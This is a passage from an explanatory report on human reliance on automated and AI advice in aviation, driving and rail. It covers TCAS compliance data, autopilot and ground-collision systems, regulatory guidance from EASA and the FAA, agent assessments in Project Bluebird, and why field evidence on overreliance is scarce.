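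Much of the gap between the simulator and radar data may therefore come from differences in how compliance was measured. The pilot in the earlier example responded exactly as TCAS assumes and was level after about 9.3 seconds. If the RA lasted 28 seconds, the aircraft was level for only 67% of that time. An average of 96.6% is possible only if the measure allowed for reaction time, the pilots reacted much faster than TCAS assumes, or many aircraft were already flying as the RA required. The share of runs with full compliance, 68%, is a fairer comparison and is not far above the 55% to 62% in the radar studies.

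Some of the remaining difference may be real. As in other experiments, the pilots were probably more alert than they would be at work. But Pritchett and Fleming urged their pilots to use their best judgement rather than simply telling them to obey, so the high compliance was not just a result of the instructions.

The same research tested ways to improve compliance. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, but training helped. Eighteen airline pilots who took a special course began to comply sooner and manoeuvred less aggressively than 16 who did not. The share of time in compliance was already high and did not change significantly.

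### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had received a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended as their own RA required. Aviation authorities later clarified that an RA takes priority over a controller's instruction. Airbus also developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the function is meant to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by the crew.

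According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the manoeuvre starts within 3 to 5 seconds. When the RA ends, the system guides the aircraft back to the altitude the crew selected. Like TCAS, the function follows fixed rules, and TCAS determines whether the aircraft climbs or descends. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, has studied extending automatic responses to all aircraft types that carry TCAS.

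When the autopilot flies the resolution advisory (RA), the pilot decides whether to stop the manoeuvre rather than whether to start it. Pritchett (2014) reports in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* that pilots in an earlier simulator study let the autopilot fly the RA in 83% of runs. They mostly disconnected it when the RA was confusing and a controller had told them to do something else. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) found that automation improved compliance overall, but that pilots disengaged it in some of the same situations where they had failed to comply when flying by hand. Automation therefore helps most with slow or inaccurate flying, and less when the pilot doubts the RA.

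Collision advice can also cause problems after the danger has passed. Pilots in a simulator struggled to remember which autopilot modes they had been using and what speed or altitude the controller had assigned. A pilot who returns to the wrong altitude could cause another conflict.

We cannot tell from the European radar data how well the function works in service. Under Method B, pilots of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of RAs and pilots of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 followed 54%. But the study does not separate RAs that the autopilot flew from those that pilots flew by hand, and the two groups of aircraft may have encountered different kinds of conflict.

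Preventing unnecessary RAs may be as useful as improving the response to them. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of RAs in crowded airspace. FlightGlobal reports that the international controllers' association advises controllers not to make pilots hold a high vertical speed all the way to their assigned altitude unless necessary. Climbing or descending more slowly near that altitude would avoid many of the RAs to level off.

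### A system that waits for the last moment

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which acts without the pilot's approval. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It intervenes only when the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. It uses fixed rules and does not learn from previous flights.

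The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. An activation during a deliberate low pass could ruin the manoeuvre and give the pilot a reason to switch the system off. Activating late reduces this risk, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. No warning or explanation could have helped an unconscious pilot. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are strong evidence for automatic intervention, but they provide little evidence about how conscious pilots weigh advice.

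Nhut Ho, Garrett Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about the system and published their first results in 2017. The pilots generally trusted it, partly because they knew of lives it had saved, but remained somewhat sceptical. The interviews also led the researchers to worry that a cue on the pilot's display, which shows when an activation is getting close, could change how pilots fly. For example, a pilot might use it to judge how low it is safe to go, and so come to rely on a system meant only as a last resort.

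### Crash rates on the road

Crashes are common enough for researchers to compare the crash rates of cars with and without a safety system. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, published a comparison based on police reports. Cars with forward collision warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without it. For cars that could also brake automatically, the reduction was 50%.

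The larger reduction suggests that many drivers do not brake soon enough after a warning, although the two figures come from different groups of cars. A 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that automatic braking has improved, reducing these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

There is much less evidence that partial automation, which steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises, makes driving safer. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found little sign that it prevents more crashes than the cars' other safety systems already do. Drivers may pay less attention when using it, offsetting any benefit from steadier driving, but researchers cannot test this with crash rates alone.

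Whether drivers leave a system on depends on what it does. In a study published in 2018, researchers from the same institute checked cars at dealers' service centres and found collision warning or automatic braking switched on in 93% of the cars that had it. Systems that warn of lane departures or steer the car back were on in only 51%. Lane systems can activate often in ordinary driving, so drivers have more chances to find them annoying. A system that is switched on may still have little effect if the driver ignores it, and this kind of check cannot detect that.

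Many of these cars combine learned and fixed parts. The software that recognises vehicles and pedestrians in camera images usually learns from examples, while the car often warns or brakes based on a fixed limit, such as a time to collision. A crash rate reflects the combined effect of all these parts and the driver, so it cannot show which part prevented a crash.

### A solution-space display in service

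The solution-space tool LORD entered service at Maastricht in 2024. It works from geometry, so it does not need to learn from past decisions. Because it does not recommend a particular solution, controllers have no advice to accept or reject, so researchers cannot calculate a compliance rate.

Researchers could test whether such a tool helps by comparing how early controllers solve conflicts, and how many instructions they give, before and after its introduction at similar traffic levels. Overreliance would be harder to detect, because a controller who had stopped checking the radar picture would perform just as well as a careful one until the display was wrong.

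## Why is there so little field evidence on explained AI advice?

As of late 2026, very few operators receive explained AI advice at work, so researchers have few chances to study how people rely on it in real traffic. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, the tools now in control rooms predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but none automates the controller's decisions. The closest system is ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that uses hand-written rules and has not entered service.

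Other systems are at an earlier stage. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the EU-funded project AWARE. In advisory mode, the assistant proposes a manoeuvre with reasons and the controller decides. In execution mode, it gives the controller time to consider the manoeuvre (30 seconds in the experiments) and then carries it out. The paper leaves open whether either mode would be workable or legal in a real control room.

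Cockpit assistants are also mostly still being tested or planned. At its AI conference, EASA (2025), the European aviation regulator, listed two of them, JARVIS from Collins and DARWIN from Honeywell, as research projects. The Stanford assistant has flown in a real Learjet, but on test flights with prepared scenarios.

Regulation also limits what can enter service. In its 2024 guidance, EASA says it will at first accept machine learning only outside the most safety-critical functions, because it has little experience with the technology. This doesn't rule out an advisory system whose recommendations a pilot can check, but it limits how much can depend on that system.

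### How long would it take to see a failure?

Suppose operators use a system n times without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000 uses.

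The pilots in the Hanover experiment had medians of 1.5 diversions and 2,500 flight hours, or about one diversion every 1,667 hours. This rate is rough because dividing one median by another does not give a true average. At that rate, it would take about 50 million flight hours to collect 30,000 separate diversion decisions, counting each diversion once because two pilots share it. An airline with 300 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would need almost 48 years.

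Overreliance is also hard to measure because only wrong recommendations count, so a more accurate system takes longer to study. Suppose crews follow wrong advice half the time, and researchers want to test whether explanations reduce this to 30%. They need 93 wrong recommendations with explanations and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the system is wrong in 1 diversion out of 20, the study requires 3,720 diversions, or about 6 million flight hours. If the system is wrong in 1 out of 100, the study requires 18,600 diversions, or about 31 million flight hours.

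Rarity is less of a problem in air traffic control, where conflicts arise on every shift. If a control centre's system made 1,000 recommendations a day and 1 in 100 was wrong, it would make the same number of errors, 186, within 19 days. The main obstacle there is that no such system is in service.

### What flight records leave out

Researchers cannot ethically plant an error like the one in the Hanover experiment when a crew has passengers on board. They have to wait for the system to make a mistake, and then recognise it. A mistake is hard to recognise when the aircraft lands safely, because nobody sees what would have happened at an airport the crew did not choose.

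Flight recordings also don't show why a crew landed at the recommended airport. One crew might have read the explanation and agreed with it, another might have already chosen the airport, and a third might have accepted the recommendation without reading the explanation. The radar data on TCAS likewise could not show why pilots did not follow an instruction. Software could record which explanations a crew opened and for how long, but this would not show whether the pilots took them in.

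Airlines and manufacturers would hold most of these records, and they have commercial and legal reasons to keep them private. Ownership rights can restrict even simulator research. Project Bluebird tested its air traffic control agents on proprietary training exercises that it cannot publish, although it plans to release an equivalent open set.

Even with full access to the data, a simple comparison could mislead, because nobody assigns explanations to crews at random. Crews are more likely to open an explanation when a decision is hard. In this invented example, the explanation has no effect at all. Crews choose badly in 1% of easy diversions and 20% of hard ones, whether or not they read it:

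| | Poor choices, easy diversions | Poor choices, hard diversions | Poor choices, all diversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the explanation | 1 of 100 | 16 of 80 | 17 of 180 (9.4%) |
| Did not open it | 9 of 900 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 920 (1.4%) |

Overall, crews who read the explanation seem to choose badly almost seven times as often. Researchers could correct for difficulty if they could measure it well, but the records leave out some of what makes a diversion hard. An airline could get more reliable evidence by first installing the version with explanations on a random half of its aircraft. This would be ethical if the regulator had approved both versions and nobody knew which was safer. The trial would still take many flight hours.

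### Ninety minutes with railway signallers

Researchers can still learn a lot in the workplace when a system is in daily use. For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced signallers in four UK control centres. The signallers supervised Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. ARS does not show which route it will set next. Signallers who disagree with it can set a route before it does, or block it from part of the track.

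A researcher sat beside each signaller from 4:30 to 6 pm and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on unrelated things, such as chatting. Most interventions lasted about eight seconds, so a typical session probably contained about 60 of them. A researcher would need years to observe as many flight diversions.

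The signallers worked very differently even at the same desk with the same timetable, and their time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their desk with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real workplaces, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence.

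The data support a link between understanding the system and leaving it alone, though the groups were small. Comparing 19 questionnaire items across three kinds of activity takes 57 tests. About three would be significant by chance, and nine were. The evidence that reliability matters less is weaker. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, and most thought it performed badly during disruption. Answers this similar cannot explain why some signallers intervene more than others.

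It is also unclear whether signallers intervene less because they understand ARS, or understand it better because they have let it run and seen how it behaves. Balfe and colleagues counted the interventions as disuse but did not assess whether they were right, and some may have prevented delays. Signallers who found ARS easy to understand also spent more time on other things, which is efficient if the system works well but risky if it does not.

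### What regulators ask for

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. How much explanation it expects depends on how the person and the machine divide the work:

| Level | Who decides and acts | An example from EASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that detects nearby traffic |
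| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | An assistant that proposes a diversion |
| 2A | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks, under the person's oversight | Conflict detection and resolution |
| 2B | Person and system share tasks and can redivide them | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | The system, with a person able to override it | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight |

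EASA calls for explanations specifically for the operator from Level 1B upward, so a diversion app would need them. They should let the operator judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests including the system's goal, data sources and trade-offs, but does not suggest checking whether pilots given such explanations reject more wrong recommendations.

Under the same guidance, developers should ensure that their system bears no risk of creating overreliance, and their tests should verify that users can oversee the system. EASA also expects organisations to monitor overreliance in service and prevent it through training. But no number of uses can prove that a risk is zero, and the objective sets no maximum rate of overreliance for developers to test against.

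A test of whether users can oversee a system may also miss the problem. The pilots who chose Hanover could have asked about traffic but did not, so they would have passed such a test. A test of reliance would have to record what users did when the system was wrong.

This guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of specifications in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, but they may be aware of the tendency and still over-rely. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. That proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of its next guidance, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The agency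 is moving overreliance from its ethics objectives to its human factors guidance, according to Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI gradually within the existing certification system, and distinguishes software that stops learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning. It contains principles and plans, and does not require developers to measure overreliance. US and European rules already require cockpit equipment to help crews manage their errors, so the FAA or EASA could ask for evidence on overreliance under those rules. Regulators have less basis for asking in air traffic control. In 2024, EASA noted that European rules contained no human factors requirements for the design of controllers' equipment.

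### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Shadow-mode trials cannot measure reliance on AI advice, because the system processes live traffic without showing controllers its recommendations. Researchers can compare those recommendations with what controllers did in thousands of real conflicts, without putting anyone at risk. They can also estimate how often the system would have caused a new conflict, but only through simulation, because the aircraft followed the controller's plan.

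Shadow trials could, however, improve the experiments that do measure reliance. Researchers could collect the system's mistakes in real traffic, instead of inventing errors, and replay those situations to controllers in a simulator, with and without explanations.

Incident reports can include the operator's own account of why they followed the advice, which flight recordings lack. This makes the reports useful for discovering problems, but they do not show how often crews follow bad advice. Twenty reports could come from 25 such cases or from 20,000. Pilots also cannot report a mistake they never noticed, so the cases of most complete overreliance would be the least likely to be reported.

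Naturalistic driving studies put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record months of ordinary driving. They can show whether a driver was looking at the road when a warning sounded and how soon the driver braked. Warnings are frequent enough for these studies to measure how drivers respond. But most cars give a tone or a symbol without a reason, so the recordings show more about reliance on warnings than about explanations. A manufacturer could study explanations by using a software update to add a short reason to the warning in a random half of its cars.

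### Grading an agent like a trainee

Project Bluebird instead tests how good the agent's decisions are before anyone relies on them. Its team adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives trainee controllers. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, then take three half-hour exercises they have not seen. Instructors grade each run on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a separate assessor decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each.

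In January 2025, the agent Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. In August 2025, after the developers had revised Hawk, it passed in every area except safety. These results are over a year old and cover only two prototypes, so they do not show what the best agents can do now.

The grading is fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and they agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees.

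The safety grades also show how to assess an agent when failures are rare. The agents kept aircraft the required distance apart in these exercises, so counting losses of separation would have found none. But controllers must also ensure that aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. The assessor noted six cases where Hawk did not do this, and one unsafe instruction. Such lapses are much more common than losses of separation, so a few hours of traffic can reveal a weakness that might take years to cause an incident.

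Researchers could study reliance by counting crews' checks instead of accidents, as the follow-up study of NASA's landing planner did. An airline could collect these counts from every diversion, including those where the advice was right. The counts would show whether explanations change how much crews check, but not whether the skipped checks would have caught an error.

Bluebird's assessment does not measure reliance, because the agent controls the traffic alone. The assessment also leaves out communication and human factors. A passing grade would show that an agent's decisions are sound by the standards of a basic course, but controllers could still stop checking an agent that is nearly always right.

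### Are simulators the right place to test rare emergencies?

One reply is that field evidence is the wrong thing to ask for. Airlines train and test crews for engine failures in simulators, rather than waiting for failures in service to find out whether pilots can handle them. A simulator can present the same emergency to every crew, with advice that is wrong in a known way, and nobody gets hurt.

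Simulator evidence is convincing for questions about what people can do. If pilots with plenty of time in a quiet simulator cannot tell from an explanation that the advice is wrong, they are unlikely to manage it in a real emergency. Simulators are also good for comparing two displays, as long as any unusual alertness affects both groups equally.

The argument is weaker for habits that develop over years. If an adviser gives a controller 50 recommendations per shift and is wrong once in 1,000, the controller sees an error about every 20 shifts. Even an experiment that saves its only error for the end of the session gives participants hours of good advice beforehand, rather than weeks. Balfe and colleagues similarly point out that participants in laboratory studies have little time to develop trust in a system.

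The two kinds of evidence can be combined once a system is in service. Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly for training, so an airline could add a wrong recommendation to one of those sessions. The crews would bring habits from real flights, and the error would be harmless. Every crew would face the same error, so a few hundred sessions could provide as many wrong recommendations as tens of millions of flight hours. But pilots expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so the results would probably understate how often they follow bad advice on an ordinary flight.
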